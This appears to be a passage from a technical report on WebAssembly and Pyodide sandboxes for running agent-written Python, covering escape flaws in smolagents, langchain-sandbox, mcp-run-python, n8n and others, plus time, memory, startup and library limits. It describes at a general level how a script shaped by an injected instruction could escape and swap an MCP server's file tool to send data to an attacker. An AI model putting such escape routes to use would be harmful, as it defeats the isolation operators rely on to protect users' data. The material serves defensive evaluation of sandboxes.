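However, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the library's reference for version 1.25.0, describes the default permissions as the minimum needed for execution and says the executor provides strong isolation. So it is only a partial defence that the executor was optional. That probably limited the number of affected applications, but developers who opted in would have done so mainly for safety.

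The default local executor was no safer. The same reference calls it suitable for untrusted code, but for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face's *smolagents* says that attackers can bypass it and that nobody should use it as a security boundary. Its recommended sandboxes are now Docker containers and three cloud services.

Tokarev and Pearl give two dates for the removal of the Wasm executor, May 2026 and "early 2026". *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), released on 14 May, still offered Pyodide with Deno, but 1.26.0 did not. The removal therefore cannot have reached users before the middle of May, even if the developers deleted the code earlier.

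langchain-sandbox used a similar arrangement and let developers set Deno's permissions themselves. It was a separate project from the main LangChain package, and not every LangChain application used it. This is the sandbox with the command-running C function that Deno's `--allow-run` flag did not govern. The maintainers archived it after the report. The flaw has no CVE number, so a company that relies on CVE lists to check its software may never get a warning about it.

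mcp-run-python offered Python to agents as a tool over MCP. It did not restrict the bridge at all, so a script could import `js` and change the server's JavaScript environment without having to get round anything. OSV's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) describes how a script could replace the other tools on the same server. Suppose the server also has a tool for reading files. A script that an injected instruction has influenced could swap it for one that returns the right contents and also sends them to an attacker. The agent would notice nothing, and the replacement would keep working after the script had ended.

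GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* lists another flaw, in Deno settings that allowed connections to localhost, the machine's own internal address. Databases and administration pages often accept such connections with few checks because developers assume that only trusted programs can make them. A script in the sandbox could send requests to these services even though it was supposed to be cut off from the network.

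OSV's advisory refers to a Node.js process, while the localhost advisory describes Deno, which is evidently the runtime the project configured. The project is archived, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) lists no solution for any version up to 0.0.22. According to OSV, changing the settings will not help, and users should stop using the package.

### Products that left isolation to others

The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel changed no code. They replied that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolating it.

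stlite's position is fairly strong. A developer uses it to distribute an application of their own, so there is normally no stranger's code to contain. In the desktop version, Pyodide runs by default in the restricted part of Electron that displays web pages. It moves to Node.js only if the developer turns on an option for reading folders on the user's disk. An escape would then give a malicious application, or a malicious library inside one, the same access as any other program that the user installs.

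For cibuildwheel, the risk comes from a package's own tests. Its experimental Pyodide platform installs a newly built package and runs the tests in Pyodide under Node.js, often in the same automated job that later publishes the package. That job may hold signing keys and PyPI upload tokens. A test from a compromised contributor could escape the sandbox, steal those tokens and publish altered packages to everyone who uses the project. PyPI had recorded more than 30 million downloads of cibuildwheel by July 2026, about 750,000 of them in the previous month, but only maintainers who select the Pyodide platform are exposed to this attack.

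Even so, tests for Windows and macOS packages already run as ordinary programs with the job's permissions, so escaping Pyodide lets a hostile test do little that it couldn't already do in one of those jobs. The escape matters mostly to people who relied on the Pyodide run being safer than the others.

Tokarev and Pearl accept part of this argument. They think a library can reasonably leave isolation to its users if its documentation states the requirement and its limits clearly. By that standard, stlite and cibuildwheel look better than smolagents, which did not provide the isolation promised in its documentation.

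### Comparing severity

| Product and flaw | Host | What an escape could reach | CVSS score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, CVE-2025-68668 | Node.js | commands as n8n; credentials for connected systems | 9.9 | separate task runner |
| Grist, CVE-2026-24002 | Node.js | any program on the server; documents and credentials | 9.0, 9.1 or 9.6 | Deno by default |
| Terrarium, CVE-2026-5752 | Node.js | root inside the container, and its network | 9.3 | version 1.0.1; project archived |
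| Terrarium, CVE-2026-61522 | Node.js | everything open to the container's Node.js process | 9.3 or 9.4 | none; project archived |
| smolagents, CVE-2026-10613 | Deno | other programs, started through Deno | 8.3 | Wasm executor removed |
| langchain-sandbox | Deno | a command function outside Deno's flag | none | project archived |
| mcp-run-python, CVE-2026-25905 | Deno | the server's JavaScript and its other tools | 5.8 | none; project archived |
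| mcp-run-python, localhost access | Deno | services on the same machine | not listed | project archived |
| stlite | Electron, or Node.js if enabled | files and programs open to the desktop application | none | left to the deployer |
| cibuildwheel | Node.js | the build job's tokens, keys and packages | none | left to the deployer |

These scores are a poor guide to which sandbox was weakest. mcp-run-python has the lowest score, although it had left the bridge unrestricted. OSV's text for that flaw uses the word "critical", but the score of 5.8 is based on the assumption that an attack is difficult, needs a user's cooperation and does limited harm. If the server's tools can read customers' files, "critical" is the more accurate description.

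Grist's three scores come from two assessments of the same flaw. GitHub rated the attack as difficult, because it works only on servers set to use Pyodide, and assumed that it requires no user action. The CVSS formula gives 9.0 for GitHub's settings, but GitHub's record lists 9.1. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the corrected 9.0 alongside its own score of 9.6, which rates the attack as easy but counts opening the document as a user action.

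The scoring of Terrarium's first flaw has a similar problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) scores it as an attack by someone with local access to the machine. But Terrarium is built to run code that other programs send it, and the version that Tokarev and Pearl tested accepted code without a login. An attacker might need only a network connection to the service, or a way to get an instruction to the model writing the code.

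### Wasm's memory protection was not the problem

In each of these cases, the guest called functions that the host had supplied, and those functions worked as written. No script read or wrote outside its linear memory. V8 did not miscompile anything, so updating it would not have helped. In the Cranelift and Winch flaws, by contrast, the machine code broke Wasm's rules.

The distinction affects which other sandboxes are at risk. In a browser, the same gap gives escaped code only the powers of a web page. A blocklist would leak just as badly in a WASI build of CPython, but a script that recovered a blocked `os` module could use it only to call WASI functions the host had already granted. The danger returns if a developer adds a host function as broad as Emscripten's.

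The escapes never tested V8's memory protection, because an attacker who can run JavaScript in the host through a documented function does not need to look for a compiler error. These cases are therefore not evidence that the protection is strong.

They also contain little information about real attacks. CISA found no exploitation of the Grist flaw or Terrarium's first flaw, but it assessed each on the day its record appeared, which was too early to expect much. GCVE's record for Grist still showed that first-day assessment in October.

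### What the repairs changed

In their published repairs, the projects either put a different boundary around the Pyodide interpreter or stopped offering it. None of the repairs removed the dangerous functions from Pyodide itself, which would have meant maintaining a special build.

Archiving a project warns new users but does not fix existing installations. Installed copies of Terrarium, langchain-sandbox and mcp-run-python still have the flaws, and no new versions are coming. Hugging Face's removal of the Wasm executor is better for existing users, because an application that requests the executor will no longer find it after a library update, and its developer will have to choose another sandbox.

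Code can still escape from Python after Grist's move to Deno, but it can do less once it has escaped. According to Tokarev, the attacks he demonstrated no longer reliably let an attacker run commands on the server. Escaped code can still use any permission Grist has granted, and Tokarev and Pearl report that this includes reading environment variables. Anyone who runs Grist with Pyodide should therefore keep passwords and access keys out of those variables, because hostile formulas may be able to read them. The formulas would still need a network connection or some other way to send them out.

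n8n's repair has had the hardest test, because researchers went on attacking it. The new task runner uses ordinary Python without Wasm, and it came with Python-level restrictions of its own. These failed at least three times in the following six months:

- In January 2026, GCVE (2026) recorded an escape that got past the restrictions with ordinary language features for formatting text and handling errors.
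- NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes a runner that had not sufficiently restricted some of Python's built-in objects.
- On 16 June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) reported that users who could edit workflows could again run any code they liked in the runner's container.

The weakness appeared again as soon as n8n's developers removed Pyodide, which is good evidence that it lies in trying to restrict Python code from within Python. The damage an attacker could do with the January flaw depended on the outer boundary. In internal mode, the runner works alongside n8n on the same host, and an attacker could take over the whole n8n installation. In external mode, the runner has its own container, and the attacker's code stayed inside it. NVD draws the same contrast, but warns that an attacker in an external runner may be able to interfere with other tasks there. Tasks that belong to different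 customers therefore need more protection than a single shared container.

n8n recommends external mode for additional security. Another passage in its upgrade notes, in which n8n announces the end of the Pyodide version, says that Python steps work only in that mode from version 2.0 onwards. NVD, however, calls internal mode the default and describes a full takeover in it. An operator should check which mode a server is using, because the outcome of the next escape probably depends on it.

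The update also caused some users to lose code, because it does not convert Python steps written for Pyodide. In *Python Code gone after Update to v2.x*, a thread on n8n's forum, one user found these steps missing from existing workflows and had to copy them back from a backup. Other companies may have put off the update to avoid that work, and their servers still have the flaw with the 9.9 score until they install the update or switch to the optional runner.

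## Limits on time and memory, and the cost of starting

A script can bring down a server without escaping the sandbox. Wasm allows it to loop forever or grow a list until the machine runs out of memory, so the host has to limit both time and memory. Wasmtime can stop a running guest with fuel or epoch interruption, but both are off by default.

### Counting instructions

Fuel is a budget of executed instructions that the host sets before the guest starts. The compiler adds code to the module to count the fuel used, at roughly one unit per Wasm instruction. According to a participant in a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance, the compiled code checks the remaining fuel at the start of each function and at the top of each loop. If none is left, the guest traps.

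The Bytecode Alliance's tests for Wasmtime 45.0.1 include a loop that counts down from ten:

```
loop
  local.get 0    ;; read the counter
  i32.const 1
  i32.sub        ;; subtract 1
  local.tee 0    ;; store the result and keep a copy
  br_if 0        ;; repeat unless the result is zero
end
```

Each pass costs five units. Setting the counter costs two more and entering the function costs one, so ten passes use 53 units.

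Suppose a mistake makes the loop subtract 0 instead of 1, so it never ends, and the host has set a budget of 10,000 units. After 1,999 passes the guest has used 9,998. Two units remain at the next check, so pass 2,000 runs and brings the total to 10,003. The guest traps at the start of pass 2,001 because no units remain. It has exceeded the budget by three units, which does no harm, and it will trap at the same point on every run, however busy the machine is.

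The check at the start of each function is needed because a program can run for a very long time without a loop. In another of the Bytecode Alliance's tests, 16 functions each call the next one twice, so the last function in the chain would run 65,536 times. A budget of 10,000 stops the program. A single instruction can also do a lot of work, such as creating an array of 67 million bytes, and the same budget stops that. A host can set how much of the budget each kind of instruction uses.

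Choosing the budget for an interpreter is much harder. Willison gives micropython-wasm a default of 20 million units, but finds the units hard to reason about and is not confident in the number. Monperrus uses 20 billion for a prototype coding agent that writes Rust programs and compiles them to Wasm. The interpreter has the smaller budget even though it needs more instructions for the same work.

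Suppose MicroPython needs 500 Wasm instructions to handle one row of the sales table. The 40,000 rows would then use up all 20 million units of fuel, and the script would trap before it printed the totals. The 500 is a guess, because the real number depends on the interpreter's build, the functions the script calls and the data. A single line of Python that sorts a list may take millions of instructions. A developer can measure how much fuel typical scripts use and set the budget several times higher than the largest result. If the budget is too small, the agent may waste time rewriting a correct script.

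The fuel count can be wrong. stack.watch's list of published vulnerabilities, *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, includes a flaw from October 2026 that let a guest reset its used fuel after certain calls and so run far longer than its budget allowed. The flaw first affected version 47.0.0 and was fixed in 48.0.3 and 49.0.1. To exploit it, an attacker who controls only a Python script would need an interpreter that already contains the instructions involved.

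### Checking a clock

With epoch interruption, the host keeps a counter and advances it at regular intervals, usually from a separate thread. Each guest has a deadline, and its compiled code compares the counter with the deadline at certain points. According to Wasmtime's *Struct Config*, malicious code cannot avoid the check. If epochs are turned on but no deadline is set, every guest traps immediately.

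A Wasmtime package for Erlang programmers, described in *Features*, sets its time limits this way in steps of 10 milliseconds. A one-second limit is 100 steps, but the guest can start at any point between two steps, so it gets between 0.99 and 1 second. The same script can therefore stop at a different instruction each time, or finish on one run and trap on the next.

Epochs slow programs less than fuel does because the compiled code only reads a number that rarely changes, whereas with fuel it has to keep updating a count. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* reports a slowdown of around 10% from epochs. In some measurements, programs ran two to three times faster with epochs than with fuel.

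Monperrus prefers fuel to time limits for agents, rightly noting that a healthy program can exceed a time limit on a busy machine because the limit measures waiting instead of work. Either kind of limit can stop a program between two file updates, leaving one file updated and the other not, although Monperrus argues that a fuel trap avoids this. A fuel trap does not undo earlier writes, but it stops the program at the same place every time, which makes the problem easier to reproduce.

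A server that mainly needs to protect itself is probably better off with epochs, because its users care about elapsed time. Fuel is better for a host that has to reproduce a failed run exactly or charge customers for work done. Either mechanism can also pause the guest instead of trapping it, so the server can handle other requests and resume the guest later. The server still needs an overall time limit, or it will keep resuming an endless loop.

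Like fuel, epochs cannot interrupt a guest while it waits for the host, for example in `time.sleep(3600)`, because no compiled guest code is running to check the deadline. Wasmtime recommends asynchronous host functions, which let the application put an ordinary timeout around the whole run and cancel it during the wait.

If the agent supplies modules, compilation needs a separate limit. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* counts it as a vulnerability when a running guest defeats the time limit, but not when a module makes compilation run forever. A host that uses the Winch compiler should also test beforehand that its limits work, because *Struct Config* lists both mechanisms as incompatible with Winch, although one of the Bytecode Alliance's tests runs fuel with it.

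After a timeout, the host should discard the guest's store, the Wasmtime object that holds the guest's instances and memories. stack.watch lists a flaw, dated 2 October 2026, in which an interruption could corrupt a store that the host kept using. Hosts that discarded the store were not affected.

### Capping linear memory

Wasmtime doesn't limit linear memory by default, so a 32-bit guest can grow to 4 GiB, and ten such guests would fill 40 GiB. A host sets a cap by supplying a limiter. When CPython runs out of space, it executes the instruction `memory.grow`, and Wasmtime passes the current and requested sizes to the limiter. Wasmtime's *Trait ResourceLimiter* gives the host three possible answers:

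- It allows the growth.
- It refuses, and `memory.grow` returns −1. CPython then normally raises a `MemoryError`, which the script can catch.
- It returns an error, which traps the guest.

Refusing a request for more memory is usually better for an agent, since the model gets a Python error it can act on, for example by reading a table in smaller parts.

The Erlang package sets its cap at 256 MB. But Wasmtime's *Struct StoreLimitsBuilder* applies the cap to each memory separately, and a store can contain up to 10,000 memories by default. A hostile module could therefore request about 2.5 TB without exceeding the cap on any one memory. An ordinary CPython module has one memory, so this matters only when the attacker chooses the module. In that case, the host can set the permitted number of memories to one.

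The call stack has a separate limit, 512 KiB by default, and a guest that exceeds it traps. Host functions lack this protection. In asynchronous mode they share a 2 MiB stack with the guest, which leaves them 1.5 MiB. If a host function needs more, the whole process aborts, so a developer who raises the guest's limit should also enlarge the stack.

### Stopping Pyodide from outside

Pyodide has its own way to interrupt a script, but it can't force the script to stop. Pyodide's *Interrupting execution* describes how a web page runs Pyodide in a worker, a separate JavaScript thread, and shares a small block of memory with it. To interrupt the script, the page writes the number 2 into that block, and Pyodide raises `KeyboardInterrupt` in the script. The script can catch the exception, or register its own handler for the signal, and keep running. C code in a package responds only if it regularly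 checks for interrupts.

This is fine for a Stop button in a teaching tool, but for untrusted code the application has to end the worker from outside. *Interrupting Execution* explains that one JavaScript library ends the worker and starts a new one whenever its user interrupts a run. Starting a new worker also clears the interpreter's state. In a Python forum thread, *callMain() multiple times in web worker*, a programmer reports that Chatham recommended it for that purpose.

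On a server, the application can kill the whole Deno or Node.js process when a run reaches its time limit. Python code cannot catch the kill, and the operating system frees everything the process held, including JavaScript objects outside linear memory. The operating system can also cap the memory of the whole process, including those objects. After every interrupted run, the application has to start a new process and load Pyodide again.

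### Memory that the host allocates

A guest can use up host memory that a cap on linear memory does not cover. If a script repeatedly opens the same file without closing it, the host has to record each open file in its own memory. If the script writes a large block of data, the host may copy it before passing it on. *Trait ResourceLimiter* warns that the limiter does not count Wasmtime's own records or the host application's allocations.

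Until February 2026, Wasmtime's WASI functions did not properly limit the host resources a guest could use. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) describes a guest that could create unlimited handles, make the host allocate a buffer of any size, or send large amounts of data that the host copied inefficiently, with the copying growing as the square of the data's length. The host could slow down, panic or fail to allocate memory, which by default aborts a Rust program. The flaw affected both WASI preview 1 and preview 2, so a CPython guest could have exploited it. GitLab rates its severity at 6.5.

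The repair added four limits:

| Limit | What it restricts | Default in version 42.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | handles that a guest can hold | 1 million |
| Host-call fuel | data that a guest can copy to the host in one call | 128 MiB |
| Random size | random bytes that one call can return | 64 MiB |
| HTTP fields | headers of one web request or response | 32 KiB |

Host-call fuel counts data, not instructions, and has nothing to do with the fuel that stops loops.

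Crichton's notice for 24 February lists patched versions for four older release lines (24, 36, 40 and 41) alongside the new 42.0.0. The developers set the limits very high on the older lines so that existing programs would keep working. The Bytecode Alliance gives 2 GiB as an example in the change for version 36. A company that installed 36.0.6 without changing any settings therefore got little protection from the new limits.

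GitLab expects version 42.0.0 and later to need no tuning, but a busy server may still need it. If 100 guests each send the host 128 MiB at once, the host needs 12.5 GiB for the copies. The sales script only has to send back a short table, so its operator could lower the limit to a few megabytes. Developers also have to check their own host functions. If `read_table` loads a whole table before returning the part the script requested, the script can use up the host's memory without sending it anything large.

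Guests later found ways round the new limits, or at least Wasmtime's developers found them first. stack.watch lists several from October and November 2026:

- Values passed through one of Wasmtime's programming interfaces could take at least 100 times more host memory than Wasmtime counted.
- The cap on handles applied to each component instance, so a guest could create more instances and exceed it many times over.
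- When a component received a temporary handle to one of its own resources, the host allocated memory that it did not count at all.
- In preview 3, the host copied and stored a guest's writes whatever their length.

All of these involve components or preview 3, which current CPython builds do not use.

### When many users share a process

A trap ends only the guest that caused it, but a crash in the host process stops every guest running in it. If a server runs 200 customers' scripts in one process and one script makes the process panic, all 200 runs fail, along with any other requests the process was handling. An attacker can also resend the script as soon as the server restarts.

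This is why Wasmtime's developers treat a panic that a guest can cause as a vulnerability, even though it reveals no data. One of the other flaws they fixed in February let a guest crash the host with such a panic by adding too many headers to a web request. Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1353* records that Wasmtime now traps the guest instead.

stack.watch lists 62 Wasmtime vulnerabilities for 2026, against three in 2025, and many of them are crashes. Of the 14 dated 29 October, 11 could crash the host and another could exhaust its memory. Most of those came with newer features that a Python sandbox can leave out. But an October flaw in the function that sets a file's timestamps also affected preview 1 and the long-term version 36. A timestamp that was too large made the host panic. Python's `os.utime` sets timestamps, but it is unclear whether it would pass on such a value.

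Dividing the guests among several processes limits the damage from a crash. With ten processes of 20 guests each, a crash stops 20 runs instead of 200, and the application's main process keeps working. The operating system can limit each process's memory, but it enforces the limit by killing the whole process, so one script that uses too much memory can still end the other 19 runs. Giving every run its own process avoids this, if the process starts quickly enough.

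### What it costs to start

A Wasm module can start quickly. Fastly, which sells a service that runs Wasm modules, reported that its earlier runtime, Lucet, could instantiate a module in under 50 microseconds. Lucet compiled modules ahead of time, so at startup it only had to set up memory and connect the imports.

Wasmtime's pooling allocator similarly reserves a fixed number of slots in advance. The example in Wasmtime's tuning guide has 100 slots of up to 2 GiB each, which take up 200 GiB of address space but not 200 GiB of memory. With copy-on-write, all instances of a module share one copy of its initial data, and the operating system makes a private copy of a page only when an instance changes it. Each run's memory use therefore depends mainly on what the interpreter and the script write. When the guest finishes, a single system call restores the slot's original contents, according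 to Wasmtime's *PoolingAllocationConfig*.

Reusing slots is a security risk, because any mistake in the clean-up can expose old data. Besides the 2026 leak between pooled guests, GitLab lists one from 2022 in which a new guest could read the initial data of the slot's previous module.

Starting Python takes far longer than fifty microseconds because the interpreter still has to initialize itself and import packages. Cloudflare's *Python Workers redux* reports that starting Pyodide on its service with three common packages (`httpx`, `fastapi` and `pydantic`) takes around 10 seconds.

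Cloudflare avoids most of the startup work by taking a memory snapshot. When a customer uploads a program, Cloudflare starts Pyodide, runs the program's imports and saves the whole linear memory. Later starts load the saved memory and skip those steps. This is simpler than saving a native process because nearly all of the interpreter's state is in one block of bytes. The exceptions are the table of function pointers and a table of JavaScript objects that Python refers to. Cloudflare has to rebuild both in the same order, or the numbers stored in linear memory would refer to the wrong entries.

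Every copy of a snapshot would otherwise produce the same "random" sequence, so Cloudflare blocks Python's random number generators until the snapshot is complete and gives them a new seed after each restore. It cannot do this for the seed that Python uses to arrange dictionaries, which stays the same for all copies of a program. Builders of similar systems for agents should take the snapshot before loading customer data or passwords, because every later run will start with whatever was in memory.

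Cloudflare's *Python cold start improvements* (8 December 2025) compares its improved cold starts with those of two competitors, AWS Lambda, which runs customers' functions in microVMs, and Google Cloud Run, which runs containers.

| Service, with the same three packages | Mean start-up time |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare, Pyodide without a snapshot | about 10 s |
| Cloudflare, Pyodide from a snapshot | 1.027 s |
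| AWS Lambda, without a snapshot | 2.502 s |
| Google Cloud Run | 3.069 s |

All four figures are a year old and come from Cloudflare, which competes with the other two companies and does not name the hardware in its posts. The figures measure whole services, including the time to start Python and import the packages, so they don't show how long a container or microVM takes to start by itself.

The snapshot accounts for Cloudflare's lead. Without one, Pyodide took about four times as long as Lambda. Amazon has its own snapshot feature, SnapStart, but Cloudflare left it out of the comparison, so the table doesn't show which service starts faster when both use snapshots. Cloudflare promised to add SnapStart to its benchmarks. Amazon charges for storing and restoring snapshots, while Cloudflare includes them at no extra cost.

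A one-second startup is probably acceptable for an agent, because the model may take longer than that to write the script, but ten seconds is too long for every short calculation. A server without snapshots can keep a few interpreters loaded, run a single script in each, and then discard it. Cloudflare also saves time by sending new requests to instances that are already running, which is reasonable when they all run the same customer's program, but a sandbox should not reuse an instance for different customers' scripts.

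These benchmarks stop once Python is ready, so they don't show how much slower a calculation runs in Pyodide than in native Python, or how much memory each instance uses. An operator has to measure both with the scripts and packages the agent uses and the time limit turned on. If a script takes one second in Wasmtime without a limit, epochs would add about a tenth of a second, while fuel could bring the total to two or three seconds.

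## Which Python programs and libraries run

A Python script can fail at its first `import` in a Wasm guest. Python programs on Linux can start other programs, run threads, open network connections and load compiled packages, but a Wasm guest lacks some or all of these abilities. Pyodide and a plain WASI build of CPython differ most in how they handle compiled packages, so a pandas script that runs in Pyodide usually fails in the WASI build.

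### Missing operating-system features

When a script on Linux runs `subprocess.run(["git", "status"])`, the kernel creates a second process and loads `git` into it. Neither WASI nor Emscripten can do this. According to Chatham, Emscripten does not support `fork`, the Unix call that creates a process. The `subprocess` module still imports in both builds, but trying to start a program raises an `OSError` with a message that the platform does not support processes.

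Threads are missing for a different reason. Emscripten can compile programs with threads, but combining them with dynamic loading, which Pyodide needs for compiled packages, is experimental and may cause crashes. In a browser, threads also increase the risk of Spectre-style leaks, so the website must send special security headers to use them. Pyodide's developers therefore chose to support compiled packages instead of threads. According to Python's PEP 816, WASI 0.3.1 is expected to include some form of threading, but Python 3.14 still targets WASI preview 1.

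Cloudflare warns users of its Pyodide service that `threading` and `multiprocessing` can be imported but do not function, so a script cannot check for thread support by importing `threading`. The error appears only when the script tries to start a thread, usually as `RuntimeError: can't start new thread`, and by then the script may have written part of its results.

Database drivers and mail clients need raw sockets, which let a program open a connection and send any bytes over it. Preview 1 cannot open new connections, and according to *State of WASI support for CPython* (2026), socket support in CPython depends on the release of both WASI 0.3 and its threading. In Pyodide, the `socket` module imports but does not work, except for experimental support under Node.js added in June 2026. Pyodide can still send web requests through JavaScript.

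Python code cannot use a GPU in either arrangement. PyTorch, for example, uses an NVIDIA GPU through NVIDIA's driver and native Linux libraries, and a Wasm guest can load neither. A web page can use a GPU through WebGPU, a JavaScript interface, but WebGPU does not run code written for NVIDIA's CUDA. If an agent's task needs a GPU, the host has to run that step and pass the result to the script.

Pyodide also leaves out 17 standard library modules, partly to keep the download small. Most deal with terminals, windows or user accounts, which data scripts seldom need. Scripts are more likely to need `fcntl`, which locks files, or `dbm`, a simple database. Compatibility is otherwise good, and Cloudflare reports that most of CPython's test suite passes in Pyodide.

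In March 2026, the developers of the WASI build still had to add zlib, the standard compression library. Without it, Python cannot unpack an ordinary Excel workbook, which is a compressed archive.

### Why compiled packages work in one build and not the other

A package written entirely in Python runs in either build if it avoids the missing features. NumPy and pandas contain a lot of compiled C code, and their Linux wheels hold machine code for a particular processor. A Wasm runtime cannot execute that machine code, so someone has to recompile each package for Wasm.

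Recompiling a package is enough for Pyodide because Emscripten includes a dynamic loader. Pyodide loads the package's own Wasm files and connects them to the interpreter's linear memory and function table, so the package's C code can work directly on Python objects.

WASI has no such loader. In the July 2026 forum thread *WASI distribution PoC*, a developer presented a way to package CPython for WASI, and a reader asked why it lacked the usual folder of extension modules. The answer was that there are none, because WASI does not support dynamic loading. Any compiled package must be built into the interpreter's own Wasm file.

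The same thread includes a small start-up script that gives the guest access to the host's entire file system. This is convenient for trying out Python, but an operator should not reuse it for untrusted code.

Boomslang, built by the software company HubSpot, is such an all-in-one interpreter. It contains CPython 3.14 with NumPy, pandas, the charting library Matplotlib, the image library Pillow and a few others. The Java version takes up about 100 MB and runs inside a Java program, while the Python version uses Wasmtime. Scripts can also use pure Python packages that the developer provides, but `pip` cannot install packages that contain compiled code.

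That restriction also keeps an attacker from bringing in new Wasm instructions through a package. But HubSpot warns that the Java version's time limit can interrupt a script only when the script calls a host function, so a loop that only calculates keeps running past the limit. HubSpot suggests running untrusted code of that kind in separate processes.

Wasmer, the company behind the runtime of the same name, instead created WASIX, an extension of WASI. *Python on the Edge*, a beta product announcement by Wasmer's founder, Akbary, describes WASIX as a way to run NumPy, pandas and web frameworks on the company's hosting service. WASIX is separate from the WASI standard, so a program that depends on it needs a runtime that supports it.

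Standard WASI has no labels for compiled Python packages (wheels). Code compiled with one version of the WASI SDK, the usual toolchain, may not link with code from another version, so PEP 816 fixes one SDK version for the life of each Python release. A standard label for WASI wheels needs another proposal, which was still on the developers' to-do list in March 2026.

### How Pyodide's packages reached PyPI

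Pyodide's maintainers had to build their package collection themselves because PyPI did not accept wheels for their platform. *PEP 783* (Chatham, 2025) gives the count as 255 packages, including NumPy, SciPy, pandas, scikit-learn, Polars and OpenCV. The collection had passed 300 by the time PyPI's rules changed.

Installers use a wheel's file name to determine where the wheel will work. "Emscripten" alone would be too vague, because Emscripten's developers do not promise that code from one compiler version will work with code from another. Certain compiler settings also have to match those used to build the interpreter. Chatham proposed defining a platform for each yearly Python release, with a fixed compiler version, fixed options and no threads.

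The change took effect in stages:

1. On 5 April 2026, PEP 783 was officially accepted, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Python Packaging Summit 2026*.
2. On 21 April, PyPI's developers merged the code that lets it accept the new wheels.
3. In June, Pyodide 314.0 came out with support for them. The number 314 stands for Python 3.14.

Willison tested the new route with Luau, a small programming language written in C++. A coding agent packaged it and published a 276 KB wheel with this name:

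`luau_wasm-0.1a0-cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32.whl`

The `cp314` parts mean CPython 3.14. The rest means the 2026 version of the PyEmscripten platform and 32-bit Wasm. An older Pyodide based on Python 3.13 needs a wheel built for the 2025 version, so its installer will skip this file and report that it cannot find a suitable wheel.

Willison searched PyPI's public data on 13 June and found 28 packages with the new wheels. They included `pydantic_core`, the compiled part of a popular data-checking library, and `onnx`, which handles a common file format for machine-learning models. The count is slightly inflated because one package was a dummy for testing and another was a weekly build of `onnx`.

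NumPy, pandas, SciPy, Matplotlib and scikit-learn were not among the 28. A sales script that used them could still run, because Pyodide's maintainers provided them in their own collection. The maintainers therefore remained responsible for the most important packages, and updates could arrive later than on Linux.

Publishing a wheel still takes some work. Pydantic, the company behind `pydantic_core`, already publishes 119 wheels for a release and describes the Pyodide build as more involved than usual. For some Python versions, one of its tools still produced the old platform label, which PyPI rejects. Pydantic also warns other authors to expect test failures at first, because tests often use threads or extra processes. Authors can skip those tests when `sys.platform` is `emscripten`, but a passing run does not show that the skipped features work.

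### Smaller versions of Python

A developer can also limit the model to a subset of Python by using MicroPython, an interpreter for microcontrollers, which are small chips with little memory. MicroPython covers most of Python 3.4's syntax and some later features, but has a much smaller standard library. It cannot load pandas or NumPy because their compiled code relies on CPython's internal C interface. Willison used MicroPython for micropython-wasm after finding that Pyodide does not support running inside a server-side Python program.

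Monty, from Pydantic, is a new interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust. Its developers report that it starts in less than ten microseconds. Scripts cannot access files, environment variables or the network directly and have to call functions that the application's developer supplies. Monty did not support class declarations when Willison tried it in February (*Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, 2026).

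Willison argues that this matters little because language models are good at using error messages to correct their code. If a script fails with an error saying that classes are unsupported, the model rewrites the calculation with functions and dictionaries. This is plausible for the twenty-line scripts that agents write to combine a few tool results, but Willison gives no figures for how often it works or how many attempts it takes.

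The argument is weaker when a function exists but behaves differently from CPython's, because the script runs without an error that would prompt the model to change it. The model also cannot replace a large library in a few lines. It can add up a column without pandas, but reading an old Excel file or fitting a statistical model would take far more code, which makes a wrong answer more likely.

Monty, an interpreter written in Rust, already blocks access to the host without Wasm. Willison compiled it to Wasm in two forms, a module that JavaScript can call directly and a wheel for Pyodide, and both add a second boundary. The direct module is probably the better choice for a server, because a script that escaped from Monty inside Pyodide might reach Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript.

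### A whole Linux machine inside Wasm

v86 takes the opposite approach and emulates a complete PC in JavaScript and Wasm. Unmodified Linux runs on the emulated processor, so it can start processes, schedule threads and open sockets in the normal way. A script can call `git` because the emulated machine has its own kernel and its own copy of `git`.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes external-sandbox-v86, a prototype that Willison released for the company Prime Radiant on 16 November 2026. The prototype runs Alpine Linux in v86 under Node.js. The coding agent stays outside the sandbox, on the developer's computer, and sends commands to it, so a command cannot alter the agent.

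The developer chooses which folders the emulated machine can read and whether it can write to them. Network access is off by default. If the developer turns it on, a proxy passes requests only to approved hosts and can add access keys to those requests without exposing the keys to the agent or the sandboxed commands. Write access to a project is still risky because a hostile command can change a build script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox.

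*v86 Sandbox Evaluation* reports that Git, Python 3.12, Node.js and package downloads all worked in a similar setup. A cold start took 20 to 25 seconds, while restoring a saved machine took 2 to 3 seconds and needed an 80 to 100 MB file. The machine had 512 MB of memory, a setting the developer can change. The evaluation does not measure how much slower programs run once Linux has started, but emulation adds work to almost every instruction.

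The emulated processor is comparable to a Pentium 4 and handles only 32-bit code. Most Linux programs that developers download today are 64-bit, and these will not start. Alpine also uses a different C library from most Linux distributions, so some 32-bit programs fail too. If a Python package has no prebuilt wheel for 32-bit Alpine, `pip` tries to compile it inside the emulator.

v86 also gives an attacker more influence over the runtime's compiler. It translates the emulated machine's code into new Wasm while it runs, and V8 then compiles the result. The attacker would still have to work through v86's translation, so it is hard to say how much easier this makes an attack.

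Networking needs the same care as in any other sandbox. The evaluation includes changes to the network relay that let the emulated machine connect to services on the host's internal address. This can be useful for development, but one of the mcp-run-python flaws gave scripts the same access.

### Three scripts in each environment

These are the usual results for three tasks that an agent might attempt:

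| Environment | pandas summary with a chart | Call to an outside service | Repository tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPython for WASI | stops at `import pandas` | needs a host function | stops when it starts `git` |
| Boomslang | runs | needs a host function | stops when it starts `git` |
| Pyodide | runs | web requests work, with limits | stops when it starts `git` |
| MicroPython or Monty | the model must rewrite it without pandas | needs a host function | unsuitable |
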